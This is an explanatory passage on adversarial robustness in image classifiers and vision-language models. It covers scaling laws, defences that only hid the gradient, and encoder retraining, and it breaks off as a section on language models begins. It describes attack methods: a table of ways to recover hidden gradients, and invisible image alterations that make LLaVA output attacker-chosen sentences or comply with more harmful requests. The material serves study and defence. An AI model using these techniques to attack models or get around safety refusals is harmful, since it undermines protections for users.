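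Schmidt and colleagues proved that the ratio grows with the number of inputs. In the setting where one example is enough for ordinary learning, averaging needs a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ to become robust. They also proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an average error of almost 50% under attack, about as bad as always giving the same answer.

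The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry of $x$ is either $1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer of the two values removes any small alteration and needs only one example. This may be why robustness came more easily on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Photographs have no such gap between pixel values. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) rederive the first result and combine it with others to argue that robust models need many parameters as well as much data.

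The theorem may not fully apply to photographs. In the simple model, ordinary averaging becomes robust once there are enough examples, because every entry of $\theta^*$ is larger than the change an attacker can make. If photographs were like this, a model trained on hundreds of millions of them might be fairly robust without adversarial training. CLIP scored 0.0%, so either robustness requires even more examples or photographs also contain predictive features weak enough for an attacker to reverse. The relabelling experiment supports the second possibility. In that case, more data helps only when combined with training that discourages such features, and later researchers did add extra and synthetic pictures to adversarial training.

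### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers ordinary accuracy, so many researchers looked for alternatives. Several reported high robust accuracy that later proved false. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker.

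Suppose a defence rounds the colour values before passing them to the network. A very small change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based search then has no direction to follow and can't find the harmful alterations, even though they still exist.

Athalye and colleagues distinguished three ways of hiding the gradient and found a method against each.

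| How the defence hides the gradient | How the attacker recovers it |
|---|---|
| A step such as rounding has no usable gradient | Run the defence as it is, but compute the gradient as if that step were a smooth function that gives similar results |
| Random changes to the picture or network make each gradient unreliable | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode | Rewrite the problem in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain |

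These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences, reducing the accuracy of each to between 0% and 9% within the limits its developers had chosen. The seventh kept an accuracy of 55%. Of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, adversarial training kept 47%, and a variant of it, tested with a smaller limit, kept 15%.

They also listed signs that an evaluation has failed: a one-step attack does better than a repeated one, an attacker without full knowledge of the model does better than one with it, or random guessing finds alterations that a gradient search misses. Success should also rise as the limit on alterations is relaxed, and should reach 100% with no limit, since the attacker could then turn every picture into the same plain grey.

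Standard evaluation now includes some of these precautions. One of AutoAttack's four attacks works without full knowledge of the network, so it can succeed when a hidden gradient blocks the other three. RobustBench bans random components, which are one way to hide the gradient. A fixed set of attacks still can't cover every new defence, so developers also need to design attacks against their own defences.

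An attack with too few steps can make a network look more robust than it is, even when nothing hides the gradient. In tests by Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after ten steps but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points between the two. Across all 42 networks, the ten-step result was almost useless for predicting which would lose most under the longer attack (the rank correlation was −0.006). How much further the ten-step attack got than a single step was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

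## How far can adversarial errors be reduced by scaling?

On CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, researchers cut the error rate under attack from about 56% in 2017 to 26% in 2024, where the attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. They did this with adversarial training on far more pictures and with larger networks. The same approach still brings gains, but slowly. A formula fitted to many training runs implies that accuracy under attack would level off at about 84% with the artificial training pictures available in 2024, and at about 90% with perfect ones.

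### The record from 2017 to 2025

| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Network | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44% | 87% | Convolutional | Training on seven-step attacks |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | WideResNet, 36 million parameters | Unlabelled pictures |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | WideResNet, 267 million parameters | Larger network, longer training |
| 2021 | 66.1% | 88.7% | WideResNet, 267 million parameters | Generated pictures |
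| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | Modified WideResNet | More and better generated pictures |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | WideResNet, 366 million parameters | 500 million training samples |
| 2025 | 75.0% | 95.8% | Vision transformer | Different architecture, very long training |

A WideResNet is a ResNet with more filters in each layer. Debenedetti and colleagues give the 2017 figure, which is for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The 2019 result, by Carmon and others, appears in a copy of the RobustBench table on Nicholas Carlini's website, and *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the results for 2020 and 2021. The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues.

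*VanillaBench* names MeanSparse as the most robust network on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is the 2024 network with an added operation that suppresses small deviations of its features from their average. RobustBench ranked it second in April 2026, because a stronger attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. That attack computes the gradient as if the added operation were a smooth function, one of the remedies that Athalye and colleagues proposed against hidden gradients. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes, MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the stronger attack, slightly below the unmodified network's 42.66%. The added operation seems to have made the networks harder to attack with standard tools without making them more robust.

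The vision transformer's 75.0% was also measured with AutoAttack, but it was not among the leaderboard's top three in April 2026. The best result on the leaderboard is therefore 73.7%, and the claimed 75.0% still needs an independent check.

### Where the improvement came from

One WideResNet design, with 36 million parameters, scored 59.5% in 2019 and 67.3% in early 2023. The researchers who trained the 2023 model used nearly the same method to train a version with 267 million parameters, which scored 70.7%. So of the 11.2 points gained, roughly 7.8 came from better data and training recipes and roughly 3.4 from the larger network.

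The first extra pictures were unlabelled photographs. An ordinary network labels them before any attack, when its labels are still mostly right, and adversarial training then treats those labels as correct. From 2021 on, researchers used image generators to make new pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, so the supply was no longer limited. RobustBench does not count generated pictures as extra data, so a model it lists as using no extra data may have been trained on 300 million of them.

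Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated pictures by training the same vision transformer for the same number of passes on different mixtures of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and 50 million generated ones.

| Share of generated pictures | Accuracy under a 40-step attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |
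| 100% | 73.6% | 94.4% |

Training on generated pictures raised accuracy under attack by almost 17 points, and leaving out the real ones lowered it by only 0.2 points. The attack is easier to withstand than AutoAttack, under which the same design scored only 71.3% after twice as much training. The gain is probably also larger than it would be for a convolutional network, because transformers overfit more easily on small training sets.

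This transformer also improved with size and training time. Under AutoAttack, the medium version scored 71.3% after 2,000 passes and 72.5% after 6,000. A larger version scored 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000.

The choice of training objective matters most when there are few pictures. Many of the leading networks use an objective called TRADES. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, it is

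$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\text{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can push the network's output from the one it gives without an attack, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. Debenedetti and colleagues found that their results varied a good deal with the objective when they used only real images. When they added a million generated images, the objective mattered less and network size mattered more.

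Their work also shows that any division of the credit is uncertain. They rebuilt the method behind a published result of 63.58% from the papers and the released code, checked it carefully, and got 59.92%. Nobody could identify the details that caused this 3.7-point difference, which is larger than the 3.4 points credited above to a network seven times the size.

### More pictures or more computation

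Training on more pictures usually takes more computation. Prach and Lampert (2024) separated the two in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* by training networks on parts of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes over the smaller parts to keep the total computation the same.

One group of researchers measured certified robust accuracy instead of running attacks. This is the share of test pictures for which they could prove that no permitted alteration changes the answer. Such proofs are easy for their networks because each layer is designed so that its output changes by no more than its input does. If the correct class's score is far enough ahead of the others, a small alteration can't change the answer.

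Each doubling of the number of training pictures raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra passes over the same pictures helped much less, and their benefit tapered off. The networks were large enough to reach nearly perfect certified accuracy on the training pictures, but they did not do so on new pictures. With long enough training, a convolutional network and a network without filters did about equally well, although convolution helps greatly in ordinary classification.

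These figures are for a much weaker attacker. The combined size of all changes could be at most 36/255, less than a tenth of what an attacker can reach by changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255. A gain of five points per doubling also can't continue indefinitely. Prach and Lampert found that the curve flattened on handwritten digits, where accuracy was already high.

### A formula for robust error

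Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to predict the results of adversarial training from network size and the number and quality of training pictures. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated pictures. To vary the quality, they used several generators and ran some of them with fewer steps per picture.

FID, a standard score for the quality of generated pictures, measures how much a set of them differs statistically from real ones. A score of zero means no measurable difference. The worst set in the study scored 35.5 and the best 1.65.

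Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training samples and $q$ the FID. The formula for the TRADES penalty on attacked test pictures can be written as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+q)^{\epsilon}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third depends only on the quality of the pictures, so it remains even with an infinitely large network and infinitely many samples. The fitted values are

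$$A=6.69,\quad B=9.89,\quad E=0.48,\quad \alpha=0.24,\quad \beta=0.23,\quad \epsilon=0.16,\quad \zeta=-0.28.$$

A second fit converts the penalty into accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

This is accuracy under a 40-step attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

The 2024 record network makes a good test. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, mostly from generators with a FID between 1.65 and 1.82. With $q=1.65$, the formula gives

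$$L\approx 0.059+0.075+0.561=0.695,$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. The network actually scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. The formula is slightly pessimistic, which is not surprising, because the training samples also included some real pictures.

According to the same three numbers, the limited size of the network contributes 0.059 to the remaining error, and the limited number of samples contributes 0.075. The other 0.561, about four fifths of the total, would remain no matter how much the network and the number of samples grew.

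### The price of a larger budget

Each step of adversarial training in these experiments takes as much computation as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with about three for an ordinary training step. The ten attack steps account for 20 of the 27, because each needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the picture. Another pass computes the network's answer for the unaltered picture, which the attack starts from. The remaining six are used to compute the TRADES penalty and update the parameters.

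The total number of arithmetic operations is then very close to

$$F=7{,}822\,N D.$$

The corresponding rule for language models is $6ND$. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in the difference, and the remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolutional network uses each filter at many positions in every picture. The record network needed about $1.4\times 10^{21}$ operations by this rule.

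For a given budget, there is a best way to divide the operations between a larger network and more samples. Minimising $L$ while holding $F$ fixed gives

$$N^*\propto F^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*\propto F^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

and Bartoldson and colleagues put the two exponents at 0.48 and 0.52. With a hundred times the budget, the network should therefore have $100^{0.48}\approx 9$ times as many parameters and train on $100^{0.52}\approx 11$ times as many samples. A simpler fit to their best training runs gave exponents of 0.56 and 0.43, or about 13 times the parameters and 7 times the samples. When the generated pictures were poor, the best exponent for the network rose to 0.73, since more bad pictures are of little use.

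With a hundred times the budget, the record network would have 3.3 billion parameters and use 5.5 billion samples. The first two terms of the formula would fall from 0.134 to 0.078, and accuracy would rise from 74% to about 78%. Perfect generated pictures would also raise accuracy to about 78%, with no increase in budget. This second prediction is less certain because it extrapolates the formula to a FID of zero, which is better than that of any set used to fit it.

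Some earlier record-setting networks were trained inefficiently. According to the formula, the 267-million-parameter network of 2023 was too large for the number of samples it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same number of operations to train a 79-million-parameter network on more samples. It scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network, and takes less than a third of the computation to run. Another of their networks, trained only on generated pictures, scored 71.7%.

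### The predicted ceiling

If the network and training set both grow without limit, only the third term remains. At an FID of 1.65, that term is 0.561, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84%. With perfect images, it is 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of just under 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, who scored 90.5% in a test described below, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect training images. 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time would need about 3,000 years to do this. But their own formula gives a score of just under 89% for that much computation, and no amount of computation quite reaches the human score. The estimate is therefore best read as the point where more computation barely improves accuracy.

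The ceiling is estimated by extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest run used for the fit took about $2.5\times 10^{20}$ operations, and $10^{30}$ is four billion times as many. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a different formula, in which poor pictures make the network overfit sooner. It also fits the experiments well, but its constant term with perfect pictures is 0.52, which puts the ceiling at 87%.

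The fit used only WideResNets trained with one recipe, so a better architecture or recipe could change any of its constants, including the one that sets the ceiling. Wu and colleagues' result hints at this. If each of their 10,000 passes covers 50,000 samples, as is usual for CIFAR-10, their transformer also trained on 500 million samples. It scored 1.3 points more than the record WideResNet, even though its generated pictures came from a single set of 50 million.

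### Attacked pictures that no longer show their label

The assumption that a permitted alteration leaves a picture's content unchanged does not always hold for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The pictures are only 32 pixels on a side, and attacks on robust networks tend to change things that people also notice. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that people no longer recognise as a horse after the attack.

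AutoAttack made the researchers' best network misclassify 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 classified each of these attacked pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Of these pictures, 727, or 28%, were invalid.

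In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had drawn in features of another animal or object, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

If people would have classified the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.5%. This is very close to the formula's ceiling for perfect pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for both estimates. But the two figures are barely comparable, because the ceiling is the accuracy WideResNets would reach if each were attacked with full knowledge of its parameters, whereas the people were shown pictures designed to fool one particular network. The 90.5% is not the three people's robust accuracy, since nobody searched for alterations that would fool them.

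Human accuracy on attacked images may also fall as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on a better network than theirs might produce even more images that mislead people.

Three raters from the same team are a small sample. Their accuracy on the 2,629 pictures was 25% lower for the attacked versions than for the originals. They got about 64% of the attacked versions right, so they must have misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the pictures that count as invalid may have been hard to recognise before they were attacked.

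Without the 727 invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The network's new score is somewhat inflated, because the raters only checked pictures it had got wrong, and any invalid pictures it got right still count as correct. Even so, the network misclassifies about a fifth of the valid pictures, so faulty test pictures explain only part of its errors.

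### A second scaling law

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a simpler law to their 320 networks. They divided the range of training budgets into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy}=50.86\cdot F^{\,0.01}.$$

The factor 50.86 depends on the unit used to count operations, but the exponent doesn't. Ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}\approx 1.02$, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. It also multiplies the electricity bill by about nine.

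For the next step, this prediction is similar to that of Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, although it sounds much worse. Starting from the record of 73.7%, ten times the computation adds 1.7 points by the law of Debenedetti and colleagues and about 2.4 by Bartoldson's formula. The smaller gain makes sense because Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated pictures, whereas Bartoldson's formula lets the training set grow with the network. Debenedetti and colleagues also noticed that networks trained with generated pictures improved faster with computation than those trained without.

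Their law is of little use far from the data. It has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%. It implies that going from 60% to 90% would take about $10^{18}$ times as much computation, but the exponent is rounded to two decimals. An exact value of 0.015 would make the factor about $10^{12}$, and 0.005 would make it about $10^{35}$. The amount of computation in the experiments varied by a factor of only about 100, and the best network reached 60.1%, well below the record at the time.

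Both laws agree that computation alone is a slow way to make CIFAR-10 networks more robust.

### Architecture under adversarial training

Convolutional networks held the CIFAR-10 record for years, while vision transformers led on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training sets, since ImageNet has more than a million pictures and CIFAR-10 only 50,000. With 50 million generated pictures, their medium transformer scored 71.3% after 2,000 passes. A WideResNet trained for as long in 2023 had scored 70.7%, and a version with a modified design 71.1%. The transformer leads by less than one point, but it has a third of the parameters and needs little more than half the computation per picture.

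Each architecture again needed its own training settings. The transformer failed to train properly with the standard optimiser for WideResNets (the method of adjusting the parameters) and reached only 75% ordinary accuracy. A WideResNet did equally well with that optimiser and the one used for the transformer. The best value of $\lambda$ in the TRADES objective was 3 for the transformer and 5 for WideResNets.

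The usual limit on adversarial perturbations on ImageNet is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 validation photographs.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
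| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Without adversarial training, the accuracy of such networks falls to zero or close to it at this limit. In these results, the larger networks are much more robust than the smaller ones. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are almost the same size and were trained similarly, differ by only 2.2 points. With 1,000 photographs, chance can move each score by about three points, so these results don't show whether attention or convolution is better.

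Differences other than size contribute to the 20-point gap between ResNet-101 and Swin-L. ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, weaker augmentation and a design several years older. ViT-B/16, which had the longer schedule, is still more than ten points behind the two large networks. Its smaller size is a likely reason, but its design also differs from theirs.

These scores aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the limit, the size of the pictures and the number of classes all differ.

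### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robustness usually report a robust network's accuracy on unaltered images, but not how much adversarial training lowered it. *VanillaBench* calculated the difference for 186 networks from RobustBench by comparing each with a network of the same or a similar architecture trained without adversarial examples.

| Test | Robust networks | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy | Loss, exact matches only |
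|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

About half of the benchmark's comparisons use a related architecture because no published figure exists for the exact one. This makes little difference on CIFAR-10 but inflates the loss on CIFAR-100. All the ImageNet comparisons use the exact architecture.

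These averages include many old networks, and the loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk over time. In the record series, ordinary accuracy rose from 87% for the 2017 network to 93.7% for the 2024 one. An ordinary WideResNet reaches about 96%, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues nearly matches it at 95.8%. Generated pictures therefore raised both ordinary and adversarial accuracy, as the experiment with different mixtures also showed. Even if a network gives up some ordinary accuracy to become more robust, better training data can improve both.

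However, the comparison favors the robust networks. The ordinary WideResNets trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, while the robust ones also trained on up to 300 million generated images. The ordinary networks might do better with the same data. The comparison also uses the original training recipe for many of the ImageNet architectures, and newer recipes have raised the accuracy of some of them by several points.

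The loss of ordinary accuracy is larger when robust networks are compared with the best ordinary classifier of any design. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a mean ordinary accuracy of 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary result of 99.5%. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.9%, 13.1 points below CoCa's 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from CoCa's extra training data. A ConvNeXt-B with extra convolutional layers at its input, by Singh and others, has the smallest gap on ImageNet. Its ordinary accuracy is about 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of the median ordinary model in the comparison.

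The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on $\lambda$, the weight that training places on robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 2 to 6, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy did not improve. It was 71.2% at $\lambda=2$, 71.3% at $\lambda=3$, and 70.7% at $\lambda=6$.

Robustness to one kind of alteration also gives limited protection against others. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalist++* that training a network against attacks limited in how much they change each colour value typically makes it less robust to attacks limited in the combined size of their changes. The record series covers only the first kind of attack.

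### Robust networks and human judgement

A robust network keeps the same answer when someone alters a picture in certain ways that people would ignore, so one might expect it to classify pictures more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with pictures on which two robust networks disagree.

They took the four ImageNet networks from the table above two at a time. A search procedure adjusted the input to an image generator until one network classified the picture with high confidence as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures, using eight classes of animals and vehicles. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two class names.

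The four networks matched people's choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks give opposite answers to every picture, so a person's answer always matches exactly one of them, and their scores must average 50%. But one network could have scored 86% while the others did worse, which would have shown that it classifies these pictures more as people do. None of the four stood out in this way.

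The scores on pictures made for other networks are better evidence of a general difference. On these pictures, the four networks agreed with people in 64.6% to 72.0% of cases. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, none of which had been used to make the pictures. These 17 networks agreed with individual people in 67.3% of cases on average, while two people agreed with each other in 81.3%.

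These pictures are deliberately unusual and fall far outside the small range of alterations that adversarial training covers. That training therefore doesn't teach a model how to separate "lion" from "race car" when a picture closely resembles neither.

This can be reconciled with the CIFAR-10 pictures that misled both the network and human viewers. Robust networks respond to some of the same features as people, so an attack on them can fool people too, but they may combine those features differently in unfamiliar pictures. Among the 17 additional networks, the larger ones tended to be more accurate, with and without an attack, but Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a network's agreement with people and its robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or number of parameters.

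## Do the gains carry over to vision-language models, language models and game-playing systems?

The gains in ordinary recognition carry over to vision-language models, because most contain an image encoder such as CLIP. The encoder's weaknesses carry over too, and an attacker can alter an image in ways people can't see to make the model answer with a sentence the attacker chose. Greater size or skill hasn't reliably protected language models and Go programs against deliberate attacks. Adversarial training helps all three kinds of system, but mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

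### What the language model receives from the encoder

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, and answers in text. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models, each have three parts. A CLIP vision transformer, called the encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connecting part converts these into a form the language model can use. The language model combines them with the question and writes the answer piece by piece. Developers usually keep the encoder's parameters fixed and train the connecting part (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Robust CLIP*).

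The language model receives the encoder's numbers rather than the pixels, so it can answer questions about a sketched dog if the encoder can recognise one. But when a small alteration makes the encoder produce the numbers of a different picture, the language model has little other information about the image.

Schlarmann and colleagues showed how much a model's vulnerability to altered pictures depends on its image encoder. They used LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which have the same encoder but different language models and connections, and gave each model pictures altered to fool the other. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people and can exceed 100. LLaVA scored 115.5 on ordinary pictures, 3.1 on pictures altered to fool it, and 25.5 on pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo scored 79.7 on ordinary pictures and 8.3 on pictures altered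 to fool LLaVA. With an adversarially trained encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo.

### Objects that belong in the scene but are missing

An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its classes even for an empty background, while a vision-language model can answer that an object isn't there. A wrong "yes" from a vision-language model is therefore a clearer sign than a classifier's wrong label that something other than the object determined the answer.

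POPE, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. The absent objects are random in one version and common in another. In the third, they are objects that often appear alongside the ones shown, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that LLaVA with its original encoder scores 87.3 on the random version, 86.1 on the common one and 84.2 on the third.

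These differences look small because the score, called F1, combines two kinds of error. Let $r$ be the share of present objects that the model confirms, and $f$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. With equally many questions of each kind,

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r+f}.$$

If $r$ is the same in all three versions, the fall from 87.3 to 84.2 means that $f$ rises by 6.5 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on $r$. Of that rise, 4 to 5 points occur between the version with common objects and the version with typical companions. So the other objects in the picture influence the answers. POPE can't show whether this influence comes from the encoder or from the language model, whose training text also mentions forks and plates together.

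*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which removes an object from a photograph and asks the model whether the object is there. The test also sorts photographs by whether they contain the object and whether they contain its usual surroundings. A "yes" when only the surroundings are present suggests that the model is relying on the background. The paper also describes a way to train models to make this error less often while still answering correctly about objects that are present. It reports that LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 mentioned absent objects less often after this training, and that their overall performance was maintained or improved in most tests.

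This training changed only the connection and some parameters added to the language model, and left the encoder fixed. At least some of the errors can therefore be corrected without changing the encoder. Similarly, on Waterbirds, a new last layer was enough to reduce a classifier's reliance on landscapes.

### What small alterations do

LLaVA has almost no protection against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. When Schlarmann and colleagues let such an attacker change each colour value in a picture by up to 4/255 of its range, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 0.0% on general questions about pictures and from 37.1% to 0.0% on questions about text in pictures.

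An attacker can also choose the model's answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences, including false financial advice, on 25 pictures each. LLaVA produced the exact sentence every time, even when pixel changes were limited to 2/255, which is too small to see. These attacks took 10,000 steps. Attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often, so a shorter test would have made LLaVA look safer than it is.

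Altered pictures also made LLaVA comply with more harmful requests. It complied with 12 of 40 when the picture was unaltered and with 24 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255. With an adversarially trained encoder, it complied with 13 and 15, respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues call this result preliminary because better attacks may exist.

Outsiders don't have full knowledge of a commercial model, but they can prepare a picture on other models and then try it on the commercial one. Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures from 2023, tests this with changes of up to 16/255 in pixel values, which are large enough to see. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack success rate of 45% for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. OpenAI's later o1 model did no better when it reasoned briefly, with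 a rate of 46% according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

Two large open models also did badly on these pictures, although nobody had designed the alterations for either one. McDonald and colleagues had them choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, with 90 billion parameters, classified 63.5% of the original pictures correctly but only 27.0% of the altered ones. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B fell from 57.0% to 13.0%.

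### Replacing the encoder

The method in *Robust CLIP*, called FARE, retrains only the encoder. Let $\phi_0$ be the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. For each picture $x$, training lowers

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z$ is an altered version of $x$ in which no colour value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. The new encoder is trained to give the worst altered version the same numbers that the original encoder gave the unaltered picture, so the connection and language model can stay as they are. The training needs no labels, and two passes over ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training.

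Training the encoder against attacks of up to 4/255 stopped every attempt at that limit to make the model produce a chosen sentence. Accuracy on general questions rose from 0.0% to 30.5% under attack, but fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on ordinary pictures. The POPE score dropped from 84.5 to 76.3, so the model made more mistakes about which objects were present.

Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to brief training on ImageNet alone. They trained a CLIP encoder against attacks from the beginning, on captioned pictures from the web, and then trained the whole vision-language model to answer questions about attacked pictures. The table compares the versions of LLaVA they tested.

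| Encoder and later training | General questions | Questions about text | POPE | General questions, attack at 4/255 | General questions, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 46.1% | 85.9 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 67.8% | 27.1% | 77.8 | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| New encoder | 75.9% | 45.1% | 84.8 | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| New encoder, second stage at 4/255 | 74.1% | 44.5% | 84.2 | 64.9% | 43.9% |
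| New encoder, second stage at 8/255 | 69.4% | 38.9% | 83.0 | 61.0% | 52.4% |

(The attacked scores for original CLIP come from a version that takes smaller pictures.)

On ordinary tasks, the new encoder by itself loses about one point on each of the three tests, which fits Wang and colleagues' description of the loss as little to none. But the version that does best at 8/255 loses more than seven points on both kinds of question. The second stage also depends on the first. When the researchers applied it to a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, training failed completely.

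The method used to make an encoder robust also affects how well it handles unfamiliar pictures. Wang and colleagues tested the encoders by comparing pictures with written class names.

| Accuracy without attack / at 4/255 | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R (artworks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% / 0% | 68.9% / 0% | 87.8% / 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% / 35.4% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 80.2% / 40.7% |
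| New encoder | 74.8% / 60.0% | 63.3% / 42.9% | 91.3% / 81.5% |

(The zeros for original CLIP again come from a different version, in this case one that takes larger pictures.)

Retraining CLIP on ImageNet with FARE lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet but by 25.0 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet without attacks had also made it less robust to unfamiliar pictures, though by much less. The new encoder avoids most of this loss but still does badly on some kinds of picture. Its accuracy on satellite images is 37.8%, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP.

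The comparison doesn't prove that varied training pictures made the difference, because the new encoder is also larger, takes larger pictures and had a different training objective. It trained on about 5.8 billion samples, whereas FARE made two passes over 1.28 million photographs. Experiments with ordinary classifiers also suggest that scale matters. Zaremba and colleagues cite a classifier with about a billion parameters, trained against attacks on about five billion examples, that kept 71% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 62.3% for the best network in the previous section's ImageNet comparison.

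### Language models of different sizes

Text has no equivalent of a change too small to see, so attackers add or replace words or characters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger language models withstand such changes better. They used the Pythia models, which come in ten sizes all trained on the same text, and the newer Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on about 60 times as much text.

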